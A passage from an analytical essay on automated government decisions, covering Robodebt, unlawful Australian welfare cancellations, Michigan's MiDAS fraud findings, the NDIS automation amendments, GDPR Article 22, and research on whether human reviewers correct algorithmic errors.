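This rule came from employees of the Department of Human Services, not from programmers. A Royal Commission, whose 2023 report Beach quotes at length, found that they conceived the scheme while the new Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, was promising a crackdown on welfare cheats. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, pointed out that the legislation was based on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. In February 2015 a minute to ministers reported that department's advice that the law would have to change. Morrison agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary legislation.

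By 3 March the warning had disappeared. The version prepared for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It avoided the legal problem by not mentioning averaging, and falsely claimed that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the department's legal position had apparently reversed. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

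Identifiable people, several of them very senior, made the decisive choice, as the tool view would predict. But the encoded-policy view is right about the secrecy, since even Cabinet ministers who read the proposal could not have found the rule they were approving.

The government had legal advice against averaging, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then reviewed benefit decisions on their merits, rejected it as the basis for a debt in numerous cases. A successful appeal could remove one person's debt, but the department kept averaging other people's income. The Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should then have abandoned or drastically revised it. Instead, the government kept the scheme for almost three more years. Alan Tudge, then human services minister, used information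 about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Commission called an abuse of power.

By then it had unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, and had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

The courts' view of what officials knew depended heavily on which documents they had. When Murphy approved a settlement of about $112 million in June 2021, he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. The New Daily reported that he thought "a stuff-up" was a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action sought to appeal, alleging misfeasance in public office. To prove this, a claimant must show that an official knew an act was unlawful, or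 was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and had a similar state of mind about the harm.

In June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement of up to $548.5 million on top of the first. About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million of it as compensation, Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Most can either take a fixed payment of $1,750 or $1,000 or have their claims assessed individually, with up to $50,000 available for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. The last payments are due in July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

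The settlement means no court will decide in this case whether particular officials knew the scheme was unlawful. Beach thought the misfeasance claim was stronger from 2017 onwards. He also thought that if the claimants could have proved misfeasance by the officials, they would have had little trouble holding the Commonwealth liable.

### A rule that outlived its statute

Robodebt's designers were warned that their rule might be unlawful. The rule encoded in another Australian system was lawful until Parliament changed one word of the legislation.

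The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, penalises people who repeatedly fail to meet the requirements of their income support, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Missing a task without a valid reason earns a demerit. After five demerits, a person whom an official finds capable of meeting their requirements enters a "Penalty Zone". There, the first failure costs a week's payment, the second costs two weeks' payment, and the third leads to cancellation and a four-week wait before payments can restart. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy, Services Australia decides on the penalties, and a largely automated computer system supports both.

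Until April 2022, the law said that the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty if a person had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament changed "must" to "may". An official now had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate even if the person had no excuse, for example when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

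Nobody changed the software, so it continued to cancel a payment as soon as an official recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse, as it had since 2018. The officials did not consider the new question either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies, found these cancellations unlawful in its report *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

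The system wrongly cancelled 964 people's payments a total of 985 times between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but on average only 16% of people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness or mental illness. Another 45 people wrongly lost their payments after the department ordered a pause on cancellations, because the system was still cancelling payments automatically under another section of the Act.

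No one seems to have chosen to keep the old rule. The department's officials believed that the amendment would only bring the law closer to existing practice. Its policy team assumed that its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the amendment. The lawyers maintained that the amended section was "never designed to support automation of decisions". Services Australia came closest to finding the problem. In April 2021 it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, the department repeated that policies and processes would stay the same, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

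The agencies' quality checks also missed the error. Services Australia looked for decisions that the legislation did not support, but both agencies had already assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. The department tested whether its software followed its business rules. In Kroll's terms, these tests could show that the system followed the rules its makers had set, but not whether those rules were still right.

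Some of the proposed safeguards would not have caught the mismatch either. Caputo's "material-model-change trigger" responds to updates that alter the rule a system applies, and here the system had not changed. The deeming provision in social security law made the cancellations the Secretary's decisions, but it could not supply the consideration that the amended law required. Rules as code might have worked better, because if the statute had had an official coded version, the drafters would have had to edit it when they replaced "must" with "may", and would have found that the program gave officials no way to exercise the discretion.

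The department needed much longer to act on the problem than to understand it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Services Australia asks about the removal of "must" |
| April 2022 | The amendment takes effect and automatic cancellations continue |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers advising on a separate issue alert the department |
| March 2024 | The department receives draft legal advice |
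| July 2024 | The Secretary pauses the cancellations without a public announcement |
| November 2024 | Officials brief the Ombudsman |
| February 2025 | The Secretary makes a public statement to a Senate committee |
| June 2025 | The department starts contacting the people affected |

The error went unnoticed for about 17 months and continued for almost 10 more after the lawyers raised it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought it unclear whether the department should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk, but found that the draft advice gave the department enough reason to act. By waiting, the department appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers. Services Australia was still warning people in February 2025 that another failure could lead to cancellation, although such cancellations had stopped seven months earlier.

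A similar delay occurred with "income apportionment", another unlawful way of calculating income. Austaxpolicy reports that the Ombudsman, in a separate investigation, found that the agencies should have made more progress in identifying the people affected.

The framework also had ordinary bugs. In April 2020 the department's IT staff found that the system was keeping some people in the Penalty Zone for too long, and a second error had the same effect after a policy change. Together they affected 1,165 people. The department's 2023 fixes caused a third error, which led to 99 incorrect penalties. Brookes reports in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that the department has repaid more than $1.2 million to 1,280 people because of such defects. After a review, the consulting firm Deloitte concluded in June 2025 that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the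 system's decisions.

These bugs made the software depart from rules its makers had intended it to follow, whereas in the 985 cancellations it followed the intended rule exactly.

### Putting the cancellations right

Repairing the harm was harder than correcting a wrong calculation, because the law required someone to exercise discretion and nobody had. Some people might have lost their payments even if an official had properly considered their circumstances, so the department decided to compensate only those whose payments would have continued if someone had exercised the discretion lawfully. Reviewers therefore had to work out, sometimes three years later, what a reasonable official would have decided.

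By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of $872,964, an average of about $1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the process unfair. People who wanted to dispute a refusal or claim for further losses, such as penalties on missed bills, had to produce old records to remedy the agencies' mistake. The department's first letter did not tell them when the unlawful cancellation had happened. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, in October 2026 it began inviting claims from the people most likely to be eligible, and it now accepts claims for non-financial loss.

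The problem extended beyond one section of the Act. According to ACOSS, a council of welfare organisations, the department later paused several other penalties because of legal and operational failures affecting more than 10,000 people. Economic Justice Australia, a group of community legal centres, estimates that roughly 310,000 people had their payments illegally cancelled, though this is not an official figure.

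On 26 October 2026 the department resumed using two of the paused powers. One lets it cancel the payments of people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks, and the other lets it suspend payments to people who refuse work. Welfare and legal groups objected. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) said in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that the department had not shown that its new processes would prevent unlawful decisions.

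The cancellations the Ombudsman examined remain on hold. The department's Secretary said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026) that they would resume only once safeguards were in place, including human involvement in key parts of the process, and that this would probably be in early 2027. The Point (2026) reports that the government has announced $44 million to repair the system, mostly for human decision-makers. When Parliament made cancellation discretionary in 2022, it also ordered the Secretary to set out a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias, but more than four years later the department has only a draft.

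### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made an error much like Robodebt's, but it accused people of fraud rather than just claiming they owed money. In October 2013 it introduced a system called MiDAS, which compared benefit claims with employers' records. One of its methods, income spreading, divided a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly across its weeks. Someone who had truthfully reported no income after losing a job could appear to have lied. The system sent a questionnaire and could treat a failure to answer as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it.

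In 2015, the agency stopped making fraud findings without human involvement. State reviewers examined 22,427 of the automatic findings and judged 93% of them wrong. By the time the agency completed a wider review in 2017, it had reversed about 85% of roughly 40,000 automatic findings and 44% of about 22,600 findings in which staff had taken part. These rates cover only fraud findings, so they don't mean that the system mishandled most benefit claims.

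In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people whose property the state had taken without due process could sue it for damages under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year. The automatic findings had continued for about two years before the state stopped them, and the settlement came about seven years after that.

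### How people compare

Nobody can work out from these cases how often automated decisions go wrong. They are well documented because the damage was serious and somebody investigated it, while systems that pay people correctly don't prompt such investigations. Some failures must also go unrecorded. The lawyers who noticed the unlawful cancellations in Australia were advising on something else, and without them the cancellations might still be happening. The cases are better evidence about safeguards, because they show that legal advice, testing, successful appeals and a minister's approval can all fail to stop an unlawful rule for years.

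Defenders of the tool view can fairly ask whether people would have done better. Officials also make mistakes and often disagree with one another. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag compared asylum decisions in the United States. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants and another to 5%. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

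The Targeted Compliance Framework itself offers evidence of human error. All 964 people whose payments the system unlawfully cancelled had been dealing with employment service providers, the outside organisations that set job seekers' tasks and record most demerits. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials overturned a high proportion of providers' decisions. Between July and September 2024, Services Australia relied on newly disclosed information in 61% of its findings that a person could not meet the requirements. Providers are supposed to record such difficulties, but the notes they passed on were often brief and generic. In the assessments the Ombudsman's staff examined, the outcome depended most on how well people could argue their own case and whether they would reveal personal problems to an official they had never met.

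Restoring human judgement may not be enough. A program can't detect that someone is struggling with an illness nobody has recorded, and a hurried official may miss it too. But the official can ask, and some of the people in these assessments returned to the start of the penalty process because they finally told someone.

Direct comparisons between people and software doing the same work are rare, and the available ones don't consistently favour either. In Colorado, the error rate for food stamps more than doubled after the new benefits system arrived. Michigan's reviewers reversed fraud findings about half as often when staff had been involved, but they still reversed 44% of those findings. That rate isn't a clean measure of human accuracy, because the staff were using the same system and may have handled different kinds of cases from those it decided alone.

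Some automated systems work well, particularly when the data match the rule. Denmark's tax authority fills in much of each tax return by computer, using reports from employers and banks. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues studied an experiment in which the authority audited thousands of randomly chosen taxpayers. Evasion was close to zero for income that third parties had reported, but substantial for income taxpayers reported themselves. The experiment measured evasion rather than software errors, but auditors who checked the pre-filled income found little to correct. Danish income tax depends on what a person earns in a year, so annual records cover the period the law uses. Robodebt used similar records to decide what people had earned in a particular fortnight, which annual totals do not show.

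## Whether discretion and judgement can be automated

Once Danish tax officials know what someone earned in a year, the law leaves them little to decide. Other laws require officials to judge whether a person's efforts were reasonable or their circumstances exceptional, or use the word "may" to let them decide whether to act. These laws are the hardest to automate because someone has to consider the individual, whereas a conventional program treats everyone who meets its conditions alike.

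### The rule against fettering

An official who has discretion may follow a policy, but not so rigidly that a person's circumstances could never change the outcome. Lawyers in Britain, Australia and other common-law countries call this the rule against fettering discretion. In *Green v Daniels* (1977), Karen Green had left school in Tasmania and applied for unemployment benefit. The law entitled her to it if she met several conditions, including satisfying the head of the department that she was willing to work and had taken reasonable steps to find a job. The department's manual told staff to refuse school leavers until the summer holidays ended, because some of them would go back to school. Justice Stephen of the High Court of Australia held that the department had to apply the statutory test to Green's own case. A programmer could have encoded the manual's rule with a couple of dates,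 but the program would have been unlawful for the same reason as the manual.

The rule still leaves room for firm policies. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and the British government refused to subsidise them because its policy excluded items under £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid accepted that a large authority might have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, provided the authority would listen to "anyone with something new to say". An official can do this without instructions in the manual, but a program can't unless its designers give claimants a way to raise the new point and a person to read it.

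Officials also break the rule when no software is involved. *AAT Digest* (2019) describes an Australian tribunal's "consistent concern" about the disability insurance agency's "rigid use of guideline amounts" for transport. Planners should have considered factors such as the reason for each journey and whether the person could safely use public transport. But those planners could depart from the guideline once the tribunal told them to, whereas someone would have to change a program's code before it could do the same.

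### Whether a computer's letter is a decision

In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office wrote to a taxpayer named Pintarich that it would accept a lump sum of about $839,000, which the letter described as including interest. He paid it, and the office later told him that he still owed the interest. An official had entered some details into a computer, which produced the letter from a template. The official had not decided to waive the interest and had not checked the text.

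In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three Federal Court judges held that the tax office had never made a decision to waive the interest. In their view, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it, and here there was a letter but no such mental process. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when computers now produce some decisions with little or no human thought. He was also concerned that an agency could disown a decision it had already communicated by saying its official had not meant it.

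The majority's test makes some sense when a template misstates what an official intended. It works badly for a system that handles claims by itself, because none of the system's refusals would be decisions, and claimants might have nothing to appeal against. A deeming provision avoids this problem by attributing the computer's act to an official, whatever that official was thinking. But it doesn't make anyone consider the individual, as the unlawful cancellations of Australian job seekers' payments showed.

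### The German and French limits

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", which is the latitude that courts give officials over certain judgements, such as the grading of an exam. The separate codes for tax and social benefits are less restrictive. They allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case.

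French law instead restricts which kinds of system can make decisions alone. In 2018 senators challenged a law that let public bodies make individual decisions by algorithm alone. They argued, among other things, that self-learning systems would allow officials to give up their power to make the rules. The Constitutional Council upheld the law because the public body has to define the rules and criteria in advance. But it held that an algorithm that can revise its own rules can't be the sole basis of a decision without the body's control and validation. Officials must also be able to explain in detail to the person affected how the algorithm reached its result.

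The two limits protect against different dangers. Germany's general rule would bar even a simple, published formula from deciding a discretionary case. The French rule would allow the formula but bar a system that rewrote its own rules unchecked, even where the law left no discretion.

### Australia's disability insurance amendments

Australia has now passed a law allowing what Germany's general rule forbids. The National Disability Insurance Scheme pays more than $50 billion a year to support people with significant and permanent disability. Parliament passed a large package of changes to the scheme on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the scheme's website, NDIS (2026). The Federal Register of Legislation lists the package as Act No. 66 of 2026, the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act*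 (2026). Most of it concerns eligibility, spending and fraud, but it also adds sections on automation to the scheme's main statute.

Section 59B lets the chief executive of the National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the scheme, arrange for computer programs to take administrative action, including action that involves "a discretion being exercised", "an evaluative judgement being made" or "a state of mind being formed". Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the government's clause-by-clause explanation of the bill, calls all three "evaluative determinations". The memorandum describes the bill before the Senate amended it on 18 August. None of the amendments listed in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) concerns automation, so the memorandum's account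 probably matches the Act.

Section 59C limits these powers to certain provisions. The Act itself lists four, three of which deal with claims, payments and maximum prices. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day. It already used computers for a significant number of them, and the Act now gives it express authority to do so. The fourth provision, section 33, governs what goes into the plans of many participants. The memorandum justifies listing it by the need to sort supports into standard groups, but the section covers much more than sorting.

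The minister can add other provisions through an instrument that either house of Parliament can disallow. If a provision involves evaluative determinations, the minister must first be satisfied that adding it is appropriate. The government is considering the rules on applicants' age and residency. It left out the new method of setting people's budgets because it had not yet worked out how computers would be involved.

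### The standard operating procedure instrument

Section 59D requires the chief executive to make a "standard operating procedure instrument" before a program can make an evaluative determination. This document specifies particular circumstances and the result that must "always" follow from each. The chief executive must be satisfied that the circumstances are objective enough for a computer to detect, and that the results are consistent with how the chief executive could decide the matter personally.

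The memorandum outlines a system in which circumstances A to D always lead to "yes", E to H always lead to "no", and a person decides any other case. Its example is a claim for assistive technology. A program could approve the claim if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on a pre-approved list and fits the claimant's existing plan. If the claim failed any of these tests, the program would refer it to a person instead of refusing it.

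The memorandum also sets out the procedure as a flow chart of five questions:

1. Has the chief executive authorised a program for this provision? If not, a person acts.
2. Has the chief executive made an instrument for this kind of action? If not, the program can't take it.
3. Does the case fall within the circumstances in the instrument? If not, it goes to a person.
4. Are those circumstances objective enough for the program to detect? If not, the case goes to a person.
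5. Does the instrument prescribe a result for them? If it does, the program may act, and if not, the case goes to a person.

Only the third question is about the claimant. The others concern the authorisation and the wording of the instrument, so the agency can answer them before anyone applies. So in practice, a claimant's treatment depends on whether the case matches an entry on the list.

The agency's staff already use procedures that look similar. The NDIA (2023) procedure for processing applications has yes-or-no steps, and staff check whether the applicant's situation calls for a priority decision. But they decide for themselves whether the situation is "urgent". To automate that step under section 59D, the chief executive would have to replace "urgent" with facts a computer can check, such as a date of discharge from hospital.

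Section 59B(7) lets the chief executive substitute a different result if the program's action was "not correct or preferable". The memorandum gives the example of a program that relied on incomplete data. The new result can take effect from the date of the original one, so a person who wrongly lost a payment can recover it from that date. The chief executive can't delegate this power or any of the other automation powers.

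### The dispute over the Act

The government argues that the program never really exercises judgement. According to the memorandum, the chief executive exercises that judgement beforehand, when converting straightforward cases into objective rules, and people still decide cases with "truly discretionary" circumstances. The program applies the rules at a volume that staff could not handle. Claimants keep any rights of review they would have had if a person had decided, and any notice the law already requires must state that a computer acted.

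The Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, opposed the provisions in its submission to a Senate committee, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026). Brennan, Sacher and Santow say they know of no precedent in Australian law for the explicit authority to automate discretionary decisions. They argue that legislation this broad should not be a "blank cheque", especially when it affects people whose needs rarely fit standard categories.

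The disability Act is new mainly in being explicit about automating discretion. Australian social security law has let programs make decisions since 2001 without distinguishing discretionary ones from the rest. Such a provision was in force when a computer system unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments, but it did not require anyone to write down when officials should use their new discretion to cancel. Section 59D would have required this. The disability Act is stricter than earlier law in that respect, but it also gives agencies a firmer legal basis for automating discretion.

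The two sides also disagree about who should set the criteria. Brennan and colleagues would generally prohibit automating discretion, and would have Parliament itself spell out any objective steps that a computer may take. Under the Act, the chief executive sets out those steps in an instrument that Parliament can't disallow. The government made one concession while the bill was in the House of Representatives. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes an amendment that requires the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. A week may be enough for an advocacy group to spot an obvious mistake, but the chief executive doesn't have to invite comments or answer them.

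The critics' most practical objection concerns corrections. Because only the chief executive can substitute a result, Brennan and colleagues expect a bottleneck, and they point out that nothing obliges the chief executive to consider a request. If programs decided all 660,000 daily claims and got one in a thousand wrong, 660 cases a day could need the chief executive's attention. The government answers that substitution operates alongside merits review and the agency's complaints process. But not every automated action carries a right to merits review, and the chief executive's power matters much more for those that don't. According to the memorandum, the ban on delegation ensures that the chief executive is responsible for the effects of automation. That is a good reason to let only the chief executive decide whether to automate, but a weaker reason to prevent ordinary staff from making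 simple corrections.

Some of the submission's other criticisms no longer hold, because it was written in May about the bill as first introduced. It warned that claimants would lose internal review, since the chief executive can't normally review a decision they were involved in making. According to the Parliament of Australia memorandum, section 59B(6) removes that obstacle for automated decisions. The submission also objected that every official example of automation involved rejecting a claim, but the revised memorandum includes an example of approving assistive technology.

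As a further safeguard, section 59E requires the chief executive to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that a program does only what the chief executive could validly do. But failing to take those steps doesn't by itself make the program's actions invalid. The government argues that doubt over the validity of thousands of daily decisions could interrupt people's supports, and that claimants can still go to court. The concern about interruptions is reasonable for payments that people have already received, but the same rule also covers refusals.

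### Whether a decision tree leaves any discretion

The Act's definition of an evaluative determination covers both decisions that need judgement and decisions that don't. Brennan and colleagues imagine one benefit for everyone whom a database lists as a citizen, and another for citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. Only the second calls for judgement, but a statute can say that the chief executive must be "satisfied" of either condition, and being satisfied counts as forming a state of mind. The memorandum gives an example that needs no judgement: the chief executive must be satisfied that a claim arrived on time, which a computer can establish by comparing two dates. Automating this decision removes no discretion, because the chief executive had no choice to make.

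Lateness is more difficult. Under the Act, people have 90 days to claim for a support from 1 December 2026, instead of two years. The chief executive can still accept a late claim in exceptional circumstances if the person made it within a reasonable time. Suppose a man claims on day 120 because he has spent four months in hospital. The chief executive could write either of these instruments:

Instrument A: if the claim arrives after day 90, always reject it

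Instrument B: if the claim arrives by day 90, always treat it as on time; otherwise, refer it to a person

Instruments A and B depend on the same objective fact, but Instrument A rejects the man's claim without anyone considering his time in hospital, while Instrument B preserves the discretion. The flow chart's test of objectivity can't distinguish between them, and none of its questions addresses whether the prescribed result would be right in every case that fits. The manual in *Green v Daniels* also used an objective criterion, "left school this summer", and the court still ruled against it.

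The word "always" in section 59D protects claimants more than the word "objective" does. A careful chief executive could not be satisfied that late claims must always fail, because the statute makes an exception. But this protection depends on someone remembering the exception when writing the instrument. The memorandum gives lateness as a ground on which a program could reject claims, and its discussion of automation doesn't mention exceptional circumstances. The agency could let the man ask for the exception after the rejection, but he would have to know it exists.

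Defenders of the Act can argue that the chief executive has already exercised the discretion for a whole class of cases. Existing law gives this some support. Lord Reid accepted very precise policies, and German courts recognise that the facts sometimes reduce a discretion "to zero", so that only one choice is lawful. If the same choice would be the only lawful one in every case that an instrument covers, having a person look at each one would add nothing. The argument fails where an unlisted fact could have changed the result. Referral doesn't help there, because the program refers only cases that don't match the list, and a case can match the list and still have something unusual about it.

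The risk is smaller when a program can only approve. If the assistive technology program ignores something unusual about a claimant, the worst likely outcome is that the scheme pays for an item it might have refused. A person still considers every claim the program can't approve. Brennan and colleagues would allow automation that clearly benefits the person. An instrument that contained only "yes" results would therefore answer much of the criticism, but the Act also permits "no" results.

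Parliament can replace a discretion with a fixed rule, since the rule against fettering rests largely on what courts take Parliament to have intended. It is less clear that Parliament did so here. An instrument must be consistent with how the chief executive could decide personally, and the chief executive normally can't ignore a relevant fact about an individual. A court could read this as bringing the rule against fettering into section 59D, which would make Instrument A unlawful. Or it could decide that the words "must always be made" override the rule for any circumstance on the list. The first reading better fits the government's promise in the memorandum that truly discretionary cases will go to a person.

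### What the Act implies for the three views

The Act mostly follows the tool view, treating everything a program does as the chief executive's own act. Every automated evaluative result should be traceable to a circumstance the chief executive chose. The Act also suggests an answer to the majority in *Pintarich*, who looked for a mental process behind the letter. Under the Act, that process takes place when the chief executive makes the instrument, and it concerns a class of cases instead of one person. The substitution power fits the tool view less neatly because the chief executive applies "correct or preferable", the standard Australian tribunals use to review somebody else's decision, to an action that the law regards as the chief executive's own.

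The Act partly supports the encoded-policy view, because it recognises that someone must settle how to exercise a discretion before a program can apply it. It also puts that choice on a public register. Most agencies disclose much less. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so. But the government classifies the instrument as administrative, although it can determine the outcome of thousands of future cases and Parliament has no power to reject it. The instrument would therefore still be what Schartum calls quasi-legislation, although it would no longer be "hidden".

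The Act also adopts several controls that the delegate view recommends, such as a limited list of powers, written terms, supervision and an annual report on the kinds of action that proved wrong. But section 59D denies programs what makes a human delegate useful, the latitude to give weight to a fact that nobody anticipated. To let a language model read medical letters and decide which late claims are exceptional, the agency would have to persuade a court that "exceptional" is "sufficiently objective in nature", and it would still have to state in advance which circumstances always count.

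## Whether human review keeps people in control

Under Australia's disability Act, every case that the chief executive's instruments don't cover goes to a person. The tool view depends on arrangements like this, because people can hardly be the only decision-makers if nobody can see or change what a system has done. But "human review" can mean that an official reopens the file and makes a new decision, or that an official clicks "approve" two hundred times a day.

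### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a program refuses a disability payment and an official reviews the refusal. To review it properly, she needs the evidence in the file and the grounds for the result, since the word "ineligible" alone gives her nothing to check. She also needs time. If she reviews 200 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has 135 seconds for each, barely enough to skim a medical report. She has to understand the law and the ways the system tends to fail, and she needs the authority to replace its result with her own.

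Human review gives people little control unless it has a real chance of changing the outcome. If a reviewer's manager treats every override as a delay to explain, the reviewer has formal authority to override the system but a good reason not to use it. This problem is hard to detect from outside, because an agency whose reviewers never change a decision may have an excellent system or inattentive reviewers.

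### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the person can insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Public bodies usually rely on the third, which requires suitable safeguards but largely lets the legislature choose them.

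The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an agency could have a clerk click a button to approve each decision. The EU's data protection authorities tried to close it in their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-making and Profiling* (2018). They advised that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

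In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score estimating how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the borrower's legal protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

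The case concerned private lending, but its reasoning matters to any department that buys risk scores from another organisation. If officials nearly always follow the score, an official's signature won't take it outside Article 22. The test depends on what officials do in practice, so applying it requires evidence of how often they depart from the score.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which puts the regulators' idea into statute. Parliament also loosened the restriction, so organisations can automate most significant decisions if they tell the person, hear their objections and offer human intervention afterwards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records involved in most disability claims. Ministers can make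 regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The change would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are lawful, and would let a company rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to the proposal. It would matter less to public bodies than to companies, because it keeps the exception for decisions that a law authorises.

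### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

These laws rely on reviewers with the right powers noticing when a system is wrong. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's research centre in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). They asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some advice came from a discriminatory system and some from one programmed to be fair. The professionals followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants prioritised their company's interests over fairness. Public officials might behave differently, although their employers also have targets.

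*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a Wisconsin county. A judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw a computer's risk assessment in some cases and not in others. Seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a large language model, would have made them worse. The trial therefore supports keeping a person in charge, but it gives no reason to think that a person decides better with an algorithm's help.

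Before these experiments, Green had examined 41 policies requiring human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. Green also argued that promising oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, and proposed that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

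However, reviewers don't simply defer to computers. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 participants and the third with 1,345 civil servants. In all three, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits had made them alert to such bias.

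Reviewers improved on the system in Allegheny County, where staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the county's model to show some wrong scores for a time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared the model's recommendations with four years of staff decisions. The model alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children, and staff reduced it to 9%. A smaller gap doesn't prove that each decision was better, but the result for faulty scores is hard to explain unless staff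 were using relevant knowledge about the cases. They had the caller's account, which the model did not use.

Reviewers who have authority but lack such knowledge can do harm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, and seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked.

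Some arithmetic helps to explain why results vary so much. Let *e* be the share of cases the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of correct results that they wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose reviewers correct 40% of errors and wrongly change 3% of correct results. If the system gets 5% of 10,000 cases wrong, the reviewers fix 200 of its 500 errors but add 285 new ones, so the total rises to 585. If the system gets 20% wrong, they fix 800 errors and add 240, so the total falls from 2,000 to 1,440. Whether these reviewers reduce errors therefore depends on how often the system is wrong. This calculation counts all errors equally, but an agency may reasonably accept several overpayments to prevent one wrongful refusal.

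### The assessor who cannot change the answer

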